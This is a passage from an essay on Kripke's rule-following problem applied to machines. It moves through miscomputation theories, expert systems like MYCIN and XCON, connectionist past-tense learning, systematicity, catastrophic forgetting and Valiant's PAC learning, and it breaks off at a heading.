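The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. Before anybody asked for 68 + 57, the person was already disposed to answer 125, and on this view, meaning plus is just being disposed to give sums. This view excludes quus as defined above, but it also counts systematic mistakes as correct answers. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. Most people would say Smith means plus and gets it wrong, but if dispositions determine meaning, Smith means some other operation and 28 is right.

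Defenders of the dispositional account usually add that only a person's dispositions under normal conditions count. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that conditions are normal when nothing interferes with the person's thinking, as drink or exhaustion would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who answers with sums might mean plus and be right, or might mean something like quus and be wrong whenever the two functions give different answers. Describing the person as clear-headed doesn't rule out the second possibility.

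Some numbers are also too long for anybody to add in a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is fragile even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian answered that the same glass could break there without any change in its nature, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. We can learn little about the actual person from how somebody with such a brain would answer.

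Another reply is that plus is the simpler hypothesis. But people don't normally work out what they mean by comparing hypotheses about their own past behaviour, so simplicity doesn't explain how they know. David Lewis argued that the relevant simplicity is in the world, not in anybody's reasoning. On his view, instances of adding are more alike than instances of quadding, so adding is the more eligible thing to intend. He called quadding "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian saw no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. If Lewis is right, his answer may apply to machines as well, since the likeness between two sums doesn't depend on whether a brain or a circuit produced them.

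Another reply is that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that nothing else explains. Kripke called this reply "desperate" because it leaves mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums. Boghossian thinks Kripke needed to argue that such states are impossible and never did. His complaint is fair, but we still couldn't tell from this reply whether a machine could be in such a state.

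Kripke offers a solution on Wittgenstein's behalf. He concedes that no fact about Jones makes it true that Jones means plus, but other people may still say that Jones does if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if Jones's wrong answers are not bizarre, as 5 would be for 68 + 57. The practice is useful because anyone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way they do.

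Wright (1984) objected that if meaning has to settle the correct use of a word objectively, a community does no better than a lone speaker. A community has also given only finitely many answers, and a sceptic can invent an operation that fits them all. Kripke's defenders can accept this, since they have stopped looking for facts that settle correct use, but then, like Winch, they have trouble explaining a mistake that everybody makes. The communal test doesn't mention brains or consciousness. A chatbot whose sums agree with people's, and whose errors look like slips in calculation, seems to pass it as Jones does. Anyone who wants to exclude the chatbot has to explain why the test applies only to people.

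### Kripke's argument about machines

Several readers commenting on *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012) argued that a machine is easier to interpret than a person, because an engineer can open it and look. They are right about quus as Kripke defined it. An engineer can tell from a calculator's circuits, before anybody presses a key, that it will display 125 and not 5. But this prediction doesn't show what the calculator should display.

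Kripke developed the point in a 1984 lecture in Austria, which Burgess (2016) sets out from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states resemble the states of a running program, which different kinds of hardware can carry out. He asked what makes it true that a physical object is running a program for multiplication.

One answer is that the object gives the product of any two numbers, but no physical object does this. A machine with a fixed memory can add binary numbers of any length by reading them digit by digit from the right, because it needs to remember only whether to carry 1, but it cannot multiply that way. To multiply 2ⁿ by itself, it must read the leading 1 of each number, then print *n* − 1 more 0s and a 1. If it has fewer than *n* internal states, it repeats a state while printing those 0s, so it prints 0s forever.

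A functionalist could reply that the object imperfectly carries out an ideal program with unlimited memory. Kripke then defined "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are less than *N* and 0 otherwise. *N* is a power of ten larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Both operations give the same answer for every product that anybody will ever ask for, so something other than those answers has to make the object a multiplier.

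Kripke responds to the natural suggestion that the object would always give the product if it never malfunctioned or broke down. Burgess considers this response the most important point in the lecture. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics has no concept of what an object is supposed to do. Physical facts may settle whether an object is malfunctioning as a multiplier, and whether it is malfunctioning as a nultiplier, but not which of the two it is. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this as a circle, because one must idealise a machine's behaviour to know which function it computes, but must already know the function to idealise the behaviour correctly.

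People rarely notice the circle because they know what most machines are for. A commenter on Feser's post gives the example of a fuse, which does its job by burning out. Burning out would be a breakdown in almost any other part, but somebody installed the fuse for that purpose. Kripke imagined a machine that "just fell from the sky", so there is no such purpose to judge it by.

### A calculator that runs out of digits

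If a pocket calculator keeps only the last eight digits of a result, it displays 10,000,000 for 60,000,000 + 50,000,000, because it drops the leading 1 of 110,000,000. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the calculator is supposed to compute.

| What it is supposed to compute | Correct display | Is 10,000,000 right? |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | 110,000,000 | No |
| The sum, starting again from 0 after 99,999,999 | 10,000,000 | Yes |
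| The sum up to 99,999,999, and "Error" beyond that | Error | No |

Starting again from 0 is not necessarily a fault, since a 24-hour clock does so every midnight. Every part of the calculator is working, and a complete description of its circuits explains the display but does not support any row of the table over the others.

Suppose that damp gets into the calculator and it displays 5 for 2 + 2, which is wrong on all three rows. A sceptic can invent another rule that gives 5 for 2 + 2 and agrees with the second row everywhere else. Under that rule, the calculator was faulty before the damp got in, and the damp corrected the fault.

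In Turing's terms, the damp causes an error of functioning, while the overflow is an error of conclusion if the display is supposed to give the sum. Both labels depend on more than the circuits. The usual reply appeals to the designer's intentions. If the designer meant the calculator to add, 10,000,000 is wrong. But the mistake is then derivative, like a misprint, which is a mistake only because somebody meant to print something else.

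It isn't always clear whose intention counts. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner asks which user of a computer gets to decide what it computes, and leaves the question open. A teacher might buy the calculators to demonstrate arithmetic that starts again from 0, and would then want the same display that disappoints the designer. Another question is what makes the designer's intention an intention to add and not to quadd.

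Because of that last question, the argument separates machines from people less neatly than it first appears to. Brains are also finite and break down, and no one designed them. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, accepts that the problem extends to brains. He argues that the physical facts about an object always fit incompatible mathematical rules, and that nothing can follow incompatible rules at once, so nothing follows a mathematical rule because of its physical properties alone. Since people plainly do follow such rules, he concludes that their capacities must go beyond matter. Readers who believe that people are entirely physical have to reject one of his steps, and whatever they replace it with may apply to machines too.

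### Stabler on normal conditions

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, thought that a small addition to the standard definition of computing would break the circle. The definition uses two ways of reading a machine, *In*, which assigns numbers to its physical inputs, and *Out*, which assigns numbers to its physical outputs. The machine computes a function *f* if physical laws guarantee that, in certain circumstances and after long enough in conditions of normal operation,

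*Out*(output) = *f*(*In*(input))

Stabler's example was a wire. When *n* pulses of electricity go in at one end, *n* come out at the other, so the wire computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged. Ramos-Díaz supposes that this wire cannot carry more than ten pulses. Its behavior then fits equally well with "quidentity", a rule that returns small numbers unchanged and gives 0 for large ones. Like Buechner, he objects that the word "normal" already assumes an answer to which function the wire computes. If eleven pulses go in and none come out, an identity device has failed but a quidentity device is working normally.

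Stabler's defenders could list the normal conditions in physical terms, such as a dry case, a fresh battery and a temperature between 0 and 40 degrees. The list doesn't mention addition, and it would put the damp calculator outside normal conditions. The list would not help with the overflow, because the calculator drops the leading 1 in a dry room with a fresh battery too, so by this definition it computes sums that start again from 0. A calculator with more digits would add correctly, but it would be a different calculator, just as a person with a brain the size of the universe would be a different person. Somebody also has to choose the conditions on the list, and the obvious reason for choosing these is that the calculator works properly in them.

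### Functions that come from a history

The American philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske looked for the standard in an object's past. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan argued that a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, which is why hearts exist today. A heart that can't pump is therefore defective, although nobody designed it. On this view, Kripke's machine from the sky has no function, so it can't malfunction, while an exact copy made in a factory might have a function and be able to malfunction.

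Millikan applied the theory to Kripke's problem in a 1990 paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning at an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. A sceptic can invent a rule with an exception that no chase has tested. Millikan replied that the exception does not help explain why earlier chases succeeded, so it is not part of what the fly's behaviour is for.

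Buechner, whose argument Feser reports, objects that for any program natural selection might have given an animal, another would have had the same survival value. Millikan can answer that equal value is not enough, because a function depends on what explains past success, and exceptions that never came into play explain none of it. This is reasonable, but it relies on some explanations being better than others that fit the same facts, which is close to what Lewis said about naturalness. Burgess has a more basic doubt, because he thinks Darwin removed purposes from biology, so that a biologist can say what a heart does but not what it is for. For Millikan, a history of selection is all that "for" means in such cases. This again raises the question of normativity, which is whether such a history can make anything correct or only explain how it came about.

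In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave learning the part that natural selection plays in Millikan's theory. Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly and is sick. Afterwards, a brain state that indicates monarchs makes the bird avoid them. According to Dretske, learning has given that state the job of indicating monarchs, because it now controls the bird's behaviour on account of what it indicates. If a harmless butterfly with similar markings sets off the same state, the bird has made a mistake. The standard for what counts as a mistake comes from the bird's own history rather than a designer's intentions.

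### Can a machine compute wrongly?

Philosophers of computing call it "miscomputation" when a machine computes but gets it wrong. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that any good theory of computing machines must explain how miscomputation is possible. On his account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform strings of digits according to a rule, and it miscomputes if it fails to carry out the procedure it is supposed to follow. He allows for errors relative to the designer's intentions, the blueprint or what the factory built, and for errors due to bad programming or incorrect use.

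Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, also distinguish several types of error, of which malfunction is only one. Many of the others are made by people, as when a designer misunderstands what a client wants or a programmer codes a good plan badly. Dewhurst replies in *Mechanistic miscomputation* that somebody else's error can't make a physically sound machine miscompute. By this reasoning, the overflow is a mistake by the engineer who provided only eight digits, and only the damp calculator has itself gone wrong.

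Dewhurst (2020) later withdrew even that in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*. An AND gate is a component that gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. If the gate becomes too sensitive, one high input may be enough, and it then behaves like an OR gate. Dewhurst holds that it now computes OR correctly. The component has malfunctioned, but the computation contains no error, because the rule is whatever the present physical structure embodies.

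This conclusion depends on taking the rule from the gate's present structure rather than from its design or history. Dewhurst also discusses a compromise in which the gate's proper function is still AND, its actual function has become OR, and miscomputation is the mismatch between them. He accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "compute". For the conceptual reading of the claim, it matters more where a proper function can come from, and whether it always comes from a designer.

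### Whether training gives a network a function

Designers of a neural network choose the training examples and objective, but they don't write down what the network should do with each input. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a trained model therefore lacks the functional specification that ordinary software has. Its behavior emerges in training, and they propose judging the model together with its training data and the program that trained it.

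Dretske's theory seems to fit such a model well. The weights have their present values because training changed earlier values that did worse on the objective, much as getting sick changed how the bird responded to monarchs. If learning can give a brain state a function, it is hard to see why training couldn't give one to a state inside a network. The network could then fail at something no designer had specified, which is probably the best argument that a machine can make a mistake of its own.

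The difficulty is to say what the job is. Buda and colleagues describe a well-known program that learned to tell wolves from dogs in photographs. Many of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, and researchers discovered that the program was relying on the background. Suppose it is given a photograph of a dog in snow and answers "wolf". If its job is to detect wolves, that is a mistake. But the state that controlled its answers during training indicated snow, and training strengthened that state because snow went with the right labels. By Dretske's reasoning, the job is to indicate snow, and the program has done it. To call the answer a mistake, one has to appeal to the designers' intention that the program detect wolves.

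Addition raises the same difficulty. If somebody trains a network only on sums of numbers below 57, every label fits both plus and quus. The trainer would have labelled 68 + 57 as 125, but that is a fact about the trainer, not the network. Researchers have looked inside networks that add. This can show what a network will answer to 68 + 57, but not by itself what it should answer.

Buda and colleagues also point out that the same output can be right or wrong depending on whether it is judged against the training data, the world or what the user wanted. If the chatbot's function is only to predict what people write, 3/4 was a success. Later training on people's ratings may also have given it the function of writing what its users want, in which case 3/4 was a failure, even though nobody had told the model about this company.

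A defender of the conceptual reading can object that people chose the text, the objective and the raters, so the resulting function belongs to them. By the same argument, a child's mistakes in arithmetic would belong to the adults who set the standard, yet they are the child's own. A better reason for doubt is that the standard that shaped a machine may have no further effect on it. Once a company has stopped training a model, nothing compares its answers with the training objective. Samuel's checkers program, by contrast, checked its own scores as it played, and a child who has learned to add can check a sum and correct it. Training can thus give a network a standard that nobody wrote down, but the network uses that standard only if it can also check its answers and change them.

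## Rules written by hand and rules learned by networks, 1976–1989

In the late 1970s and the 1980s, researchers built machines that could either take on new rules or learn from their mistakes, but not both. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task, could use a new rule as soon as somebody typed it in, but they rarely improved without such help. Neural networks improved by correcting their errors, but nobody could simply tell them a rule. The two abilities are therefore separable, though people who say that machines have neither usually treat this as a single failing.

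### A missing rule in MYCIN

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, identified the bacteria most likely to be causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge took the form of several hundred if-then rules. In plain English, Rule 184 reads:

If the organism's family is unknown, and the organism is gram-negative on a standard staining test, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, then there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

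The number is a certainty factor, which can be at most 1. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.3 and 0.8 gave 0.86. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, decided which rules to try. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that drew conclusions about identity, then the rules that could establish their conditions, and so on until it reached facts the doctor could supply. Anyone could therefore add a medical rule without changing the inference engine, much as McCarthy had hoped for his advice taker.

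In 1976 the computer scientist Randall Davis completed TEIRESIAS, a program meant to let a doctor who knew no programming correct MYCIN. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, prints the record of one session. MYCIN had listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes of an infection. The user replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, were missing. The correction went as follows:

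1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced *Pseudomonas*. The user accepted the rule but replied that its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have worked out that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae.
2. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have established the family, and marked the condition that had blocked each one. The second, for instance, applied only to infections caught in hospital. The user found nothing wrong with either rule, so a rule had to be missing.
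3. The user typed in a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS turned its two conditions into four, and the user corrected the translation.
4. TEIRESIAS kept statistics on the existing rules. Most rules about an organism's family that mentioned these two conditions also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, so it proposed a third condition, which the user accepted.
5. TEIRESIAS ran the case again with the new rule, and all three errors had gone.

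The new rule, number 383, gives strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae if the patient has a certain bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism entered through the gut. Once MYCIN could establish the family, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule, which applied only when the family was known, added the two missing bacteria.

Davis had created the error himself by deleting a rule, and he played the doctor. The session therefore shows how the method works but not how often practising doctors would succeed with it. The rerun also checked only one patient, and a rule that fixes one case can cause an error in another. TEIRESIAS located the fault efficiently, but a person had to notice the error and supply the missing knowledge. Davis wrote that the program did not try to derive new knowledge on its own.

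### The cost of changing XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, kept up this kind of correction for years. It let customers choose individual components, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. Its expert system XCON, at first called R1, checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go. McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, recounts that his first version had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. Five months later it had about 750, because the special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. In a trial on 50 orders it made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

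Factory staff began to use XCON regularly and to fill in a form whenever they thought it had made a mistake. Between May and December 1980 they reported problems with about 40% of orders. Faulty or missing rules caused about two fifths of these problems, and the rest came from wrong component descriptions, bad input and confusion among the staff reporting them. XCON improved because specialists at Digital learned from its mistakes and wrote new rules.

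The number of rules in XCON kept rising, from 2,500 in Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984) to about 3,500 in Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986), after more than 50 person-years of work. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Much of this revision was needed because Digital kept changing its products, not because the rules had been wrong. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that product knowledge at AT&T sometimes changed almost as fast.

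A new rule could also interfere with old ones. McDermott explains that when several rules applied at once, XCON's programming language generally ran the most specific one first. That rule's action could change the situation so that a more general rule no longer applied. Suppose a program for writing letters has the rule "If a letter is unfinished, put the day first in its date." Someone adds "If an unfinished letter is to a supplier, add the order number and mark it finished." The second rule is more specific, so it runs first and marks the letter finished, and the first rule no longer applies. The program stops putting the day first in letters to suppliers, though each rule looks sensible by itself and the second doesn't mention dates.

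Bobrow and colleagues note that Digital's staff sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules because a correction interacted with earlier ones. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's upkeep a "nightmare" and blame the difficulty of telling what each rule was for. Digital eventually developed a new language, RIME, to make changes easier.

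XCON was still a success. By 1986 it configured more than 97% of orders for one of Digital's main families of computers, and McDermott had added large new abilities with almost no change to the existing rules. Rules were not uniquely difficult to modify, either. Bottaci (1985) concluded that rules are convenient to modify only when someone has organised the knowledge suitably, and that other representations are then just as convenient. XCON is good evidence that a machine can take on new rules, and that adding them gets harder when thousands are already in place.

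McDermott thought that adding to the program piecemeal would probably leave its rules convoluted, "given our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". When his team rewrote the program from scratch in 1980, they needed only about 500 rules to do what had previously taken 750.

### A network that learned the past tense

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a neural network that learned to form the past tense of English verbs. It received the sound of a verb, such as "look", and had to produce the sound of its past tense. Nobody gave it the rule "add -ed" or a list of exceptions.

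The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with a weight between every input and every output, 211,600 in all. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds. "Came", for example, consists of the triples start-*k*-*a*, *k*-*a*-*m* and *a*-*m*-end, and each triple switched on several units. Each output unit added up the weights from the active inputs, and a higher total made it more likely to switch on. When an output unit was wrong, the training procedure adjusted its weights as it would a perceptron's. A separate program then converted the pattern of outputs into a word.

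Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through the list, it had mostly mastered them. The researchers then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 passes. It began to treat irregular verbs as regular, favouring forms like "comed" over "came", and then gradually recovered.

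Many children similarly start by saying "went", then say "goed" some of the time, and later return to "went". In 1992 the psychologist Gary Marcus and his colleagues examined the recorded speech of 83 children and found that such errors were uncommon, typically occurring in about 2.5% of irregular past-tense forms.

The network also got about 92% of the output features right on 72 regular verbs that were not in its training set. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a learner can behave as if it knew a rule without storing one.

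### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique of the network in 1988. They pointed out that a word consists of many features, so a network can get most of them right and still produce the wrong word. This network failed to produce the right past tense for about a third of the new regular verbs. It gave "squakt" for "squat" and "membled" for "mail". A child who hasn't learned the past tense of "mail" may say "mail" or "mailed", but not "membled".

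They also argued that the dip in performance came from the order of training. Only 20% of the first ten verbs were regular, compared with 80% of the 420. The sudden increase in regular verbs pushed the weights towards "-ed". Records of children's speech show no such change in vocabulary when they begin to say "goed".

Another objection was that the network received only a verb's sound, so it could not give different past tenses to verbs that sound the same. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", and an army that puts a ring of soldiers around a city has "ringed" it. Pinker and Prince argued that people apply the rule "add -ed" to a verb because it is a verb, whatever it sounds like. They also observed that the network could learn patterns found in no human language, such as reversing the order of a word's sounds, as easily as real ones.

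These criticisms badly damaged the 1986 model, but they count against networks in general only if better networks fail in the same way. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman reported in 1993 that a network with an extra layer of units made occasional errors like children's when its vocabulary grew gradually. In 2018 the computational linguists Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network that processes a word sound by sound. It produced the right past tense for about 99% of regular verbs it had not been trained on, which largely answers the objection based on errors like "membled". A year later, however, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that copies of such a network with different random starting weights gave different past tenses for invented verbs, and that they matched people's answers less well than an older model built on rules.

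### What it means to have a rule

Pinker and Prince hold that having the past-tense rule means having a mental operation that applies to any verb. The rule contains a variable, "verb stem", which any verb stem can fill, including a newly invented one. Rumelhart and McClelland treat "add -ed" as a summary of what the network does. Its weights produce the regularity, but no part of the network represents or uses the rule. On this view, a linguist's rule describes a speaker's dispositions in the way that Dreyfus's formula about curvature describes a cyclist.

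"Goed" seems to support Pinker and Prince's view. Children don't copy it from adults, who say "went", and random errors would not so regularly end in "-ed". The child appears to be correctly applying a rule to an irregular verb, so "goed" is right by the rule "add -ed" but wrong by the usage of English speakers. Pinker and his colleagues later proposed that children store irregular forms in memory and that a stored form normally blocks the rule. On this account, a child who doesn't remember "went" in time applies the rule and says "goed".

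But the 1986 network made the same kind of mistake without a stored rule, because weights that many regular verbs had strengthened also acted on the irregular ones. The mistake alone therefore shows that a child has generalized, but not that the child has a rule in Pinker and Prince's sense. By Sellars's standard, both child and network at least show pattern-governed behaviour, since the "-ed" occurs because of a pattern in the examples that shaped them. Showing more would require evidence such as a child using "ringed" for the soldiers and "rang" for the bell, because that choice depends on the kind of verb, not its sound.

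The dispute in the 1980s was about what mechanism produces the behaviour. Even if that mechanism used a stored rule, this would not settle Kripke's question of what makes some outputs correct and others mistakes.

### The argument from systematicity

In the same year as Pinker and Prince's critique, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument against networks as models of the mind. It starts from systematicity, the fact that some abilities come together. Nobody understands "John loves Mary" without being able to understand "Mary loves John". The argument goes as follows:

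1. Human thought is systematic throughout, so this can't be an accident.
2. In a classical machine, thoughts are symbols made of parts, and the machine's operations depend on how the parts fit together. A machine that can build "John loves Mary" from its parts can use the same parts and operations to build "Mary loves John".
3. A network can have one unit for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", and nothing about networks as such prevents it from having the first without the second.
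4. So the fact that a mind is a network wouldn't explain its systematicity. If a network is systematic, that is because somebody has arranged it to work as a classical machine.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a classical machine's basic operations can be built into its hardware instead of written down as rules, but they held that its symbols must have parts.

A classical machine isn't guaranteed to be systematic either, because a programmer could give it a rule that accepts "John" but not "Mary" as the one who loves. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore also need to assume that the rules apply to all names alike, and a defender of networks can make a similar assumption about how training shapes the weights. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that a network can represent a sentence as a pattern across many units, built from patterns for its words and their roles. Much of the argument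 that followed was about whether this is an alternative to classical machines or only a way to build one.

Systematicity can be tested with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and how to combine them, while another had learned the hundred sentences separately. The two would agree on all hundred, but if each were taught a sentence with a new name, only the first should understand that name with the other nine predicates.

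Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave networks a test of this kind in 2018. The networks had to turn commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" became two walking steps. In training, they saw "jump" only by itself, along with thousands of longer commands that used other verbs. On new commands such as "jump twice", even the best network was right only about 1% of the time, although networks did well when the new commands closely resembled the training examples. In 2023 Lake and Baroni gave a stronger answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so that it had to work out what each new word meant from a few examples and then combine it with others. This network got more than 99% of the "jump" commands right.

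Russin and colleagues call this metalearning, or learning to learn, and present findings suggesting that training a language model on a large body of text has a similar effect. The 2023 result refutes the view that networks can't learn to be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn are still right on the narrower point that nothing about networks as such guarantees it, because the same type of network can lack the ability after one course of training and have it after another. But people also go through a long education, so it may be wrong to ask for a guarantee.

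### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported a more serious problem for a machine meant to keep learning. Their network had a hidden layer of units between the inputs and the outputs, so it could learn distinctions that a simple perceptron can't. It was trained by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

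McCloskey and Cohen first taught the network 17 addition facts involving 1, such as 4 + 1 = 5, until it knew them all. Then they taught it 17 facts involving 2, such as 4 + 2 = 6, without going back to the first set. According to a 1999 review by the psychologist Robert French, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to about 20% within five rounds of the new training, and to almost zero after five more. Changing the number of hidden units or the size of each adjustment did not solve the problem. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting.

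McCloskey and Cohen also used a network to try to reproduce a 1959 experiment in which volunteers learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with different second words. After learning the second list, the volunteers still remembered about half of the first, but the network had lost virtually all of it.

The network forgets because the same weights store both sets of facts. A much smaller network can illustrate this. It has two inputs and two weights, multiplies each input by its weight, and adds the results. It should output 10 for the inputs (1,1) and 1 for the inputs (1,0). After each mistake, the training procedure makes the smallest change to the weights that corrects the output.

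| Stage | Weights | Answer to (1,1) | Answer to (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on (1,1) | (5,5) | 10 | 5 |
| After training on (1,0) | (1,5) | 6 | 1 |

The second correction lowers the first weight from 5 to 1. This corrects the second answer, but the first answer depends on the same weight and falls from 10 to 6. Training on (1,0) does not correct for this, because the procedure adjusts the weights only in response to errors on the current case.

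The network can give both answers, since the weights (1,9) produce 10 and 1. If training alternates between the two cases, the weights move through (3,7), (1,7), (2,8) and (1,8) and approach (1,9). A larger network can likewise learn both sets of addition facts if it is trained on them together. Rumelhart and McClelland's network recovered "came" because they had kept the first ten verbs in the training list when they added the others. Most later remedies either reuse old examples or limit changes to the weights that matter most for them.

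The shared weights that cause forgetting also let a network apply what it learns about one case to others. A correction to "look" helps with "cook" because the two verbs switch on many of the same units. If each verb had its own weights, learning one could neither damage nor help another. Changes to XCON had side effects too, but an engineer could print the rules involved and read them. McCloskey and Cohen's network had no separate entry for 4 + 1 that anyone could read, protect or restore. Researchers have since learned to alter individual facts in a language model's weights, but in 1989 the usual way to restore a network's old answer was to train it again.

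## When past cases justify a prediction: statistical learning theory and its critics, from 1984

A network that has learned 420 verbs is of little use unless it also does well on other verbs. Hume argued that no chain of reasoning leads from observed cases to unobserved ones. But mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about how often a rule that fits past examples will fail on new ones. Each theorem assumes something about how the new cases are related to the old ones, so the theorems don't refute Hume, but they make clear how much one has to assume.

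### Valiant's definition of learning

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, set out an influential framework in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. People can recognise tables without being able to describe how they do it, and Valiant wanted to know which skills of this kind a machine could learn from examples in a feasible time.

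In Valiant's framework, the learner receives examples drawn at random from nature. Some kinds turn up more often than others, but the learner doesn't need to know how often. The learner may also have an "oracle", perhaps a human expert, who says whether a given case falls under the concept. This resembles Gold's informant, except that the learner chooses the cases. Valiant limited the teacher's power because a teacher who could arrange the examples in any order might use them to encode the program, which would be programming the learner rather than teaching it.

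Gold required the learner to find exactly the right answer, whereas Valiant allowed its rule to be wrong in a small fraction of cases. He also allowed the learner to fail altogether with a small probability, since an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. Researchers now call this probably approximately correct learning.

Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn full of marbles. Suppose there are ten types, and somebody wants a sample that includes the types of at least 99% of the marbles. He proved that 2*h*(*S* + ln *h*) draws are enough, where *S* is the number of types and 1/*h* is both the fraction of marbles whose types the sample may miss and the permitted chance of failure. With *S* = 10 and *h* = 100, that is about 2,920 draws. The result holds however common or rare each type is. Any types the sample misses are probably rare, so they will seldom turn up later.

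### A guarantee and its premises

The simplest guarantee about rules covers a learner that chooses from a finite list, *H*, of |*H*| rules. It takes four steps to derive:

1. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases.
2. A bad rule gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits *m* independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
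3. The list contains at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*).
4. Let δ be the chance of failure that the learner will accept. Setting |*H*|e^(−ε*m*) equal to δ gives ε = (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))/*m*.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, any rule on the list that fits all *m* examples has an error rate no higher than this ε. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules for how a company writes its dates, and one of them fits 1,000 letters. If δ is 0.05, the bound is (6.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 1%.

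The bound grows slowly with the length of the list, reaching only 1.7% for a million rules. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, enough to label a thousand cases in every possible way, it rises to about 70%, which is worse than the error rate expected from tossing a coin. Some rule on such a long list will fit the cases however they are labelled, so finding one that fits is no achievement.

The guarantee holds only if someone fixes the list of rules before looking at the examples, since otherwise they could write a rule to match them. More importantly, the examples and the new cases must be independent draws from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. The 5% is the chance of drawing a misleading sample. The 1% is an average over all cases, so a rule within the bound could still be wrong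 in every letter to one rare kind of customer.

Hume's question applies to the proof's premise about the source. The proof is a valid demonstrative argument, but this premise is a claim about the world that one can deny without contradiction. Evidence that the source has been stable so far is evidence about the past, and doesn't establish that the source will stay stable.

People can sometimes make the premise true by sampling at random. If the company draws a thousand letters at random from an archive of a million, the draw ensures that the sample and the unread letters come from the same source. An inference to the rest of the archive then needs only the assumption that the draw was random, not that the future will resemble the past. This covers a good deal of practical work, but not predictions about next year's letters, because they are not in the archive.

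The theorem also does not help to choose between "put the day first" and the grue-like rule "put the day first until the end of the year". If every letter in the archive is from this year, both rules fit the sample. The guarantee rightly applies to both, since either rule will work for letters from that source. The rules differ only for letters written after this year, which the guarantee does not cover.

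The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but finding a rule that fits them may still take far too long. Valiant pointed out that a secure code is easy to compute with the key, but nobody can work it out from examples of coded messages. If secure codes exist, then neither people nor machines can learn some simple procedures in practice. He suggested that a teacher might have to break a complicated concept into simpler ones, name them and put them in order, much as a programmer would, which would make the difference between being taught and being programmed one of degree.

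### Vapnik's theory and Popper's

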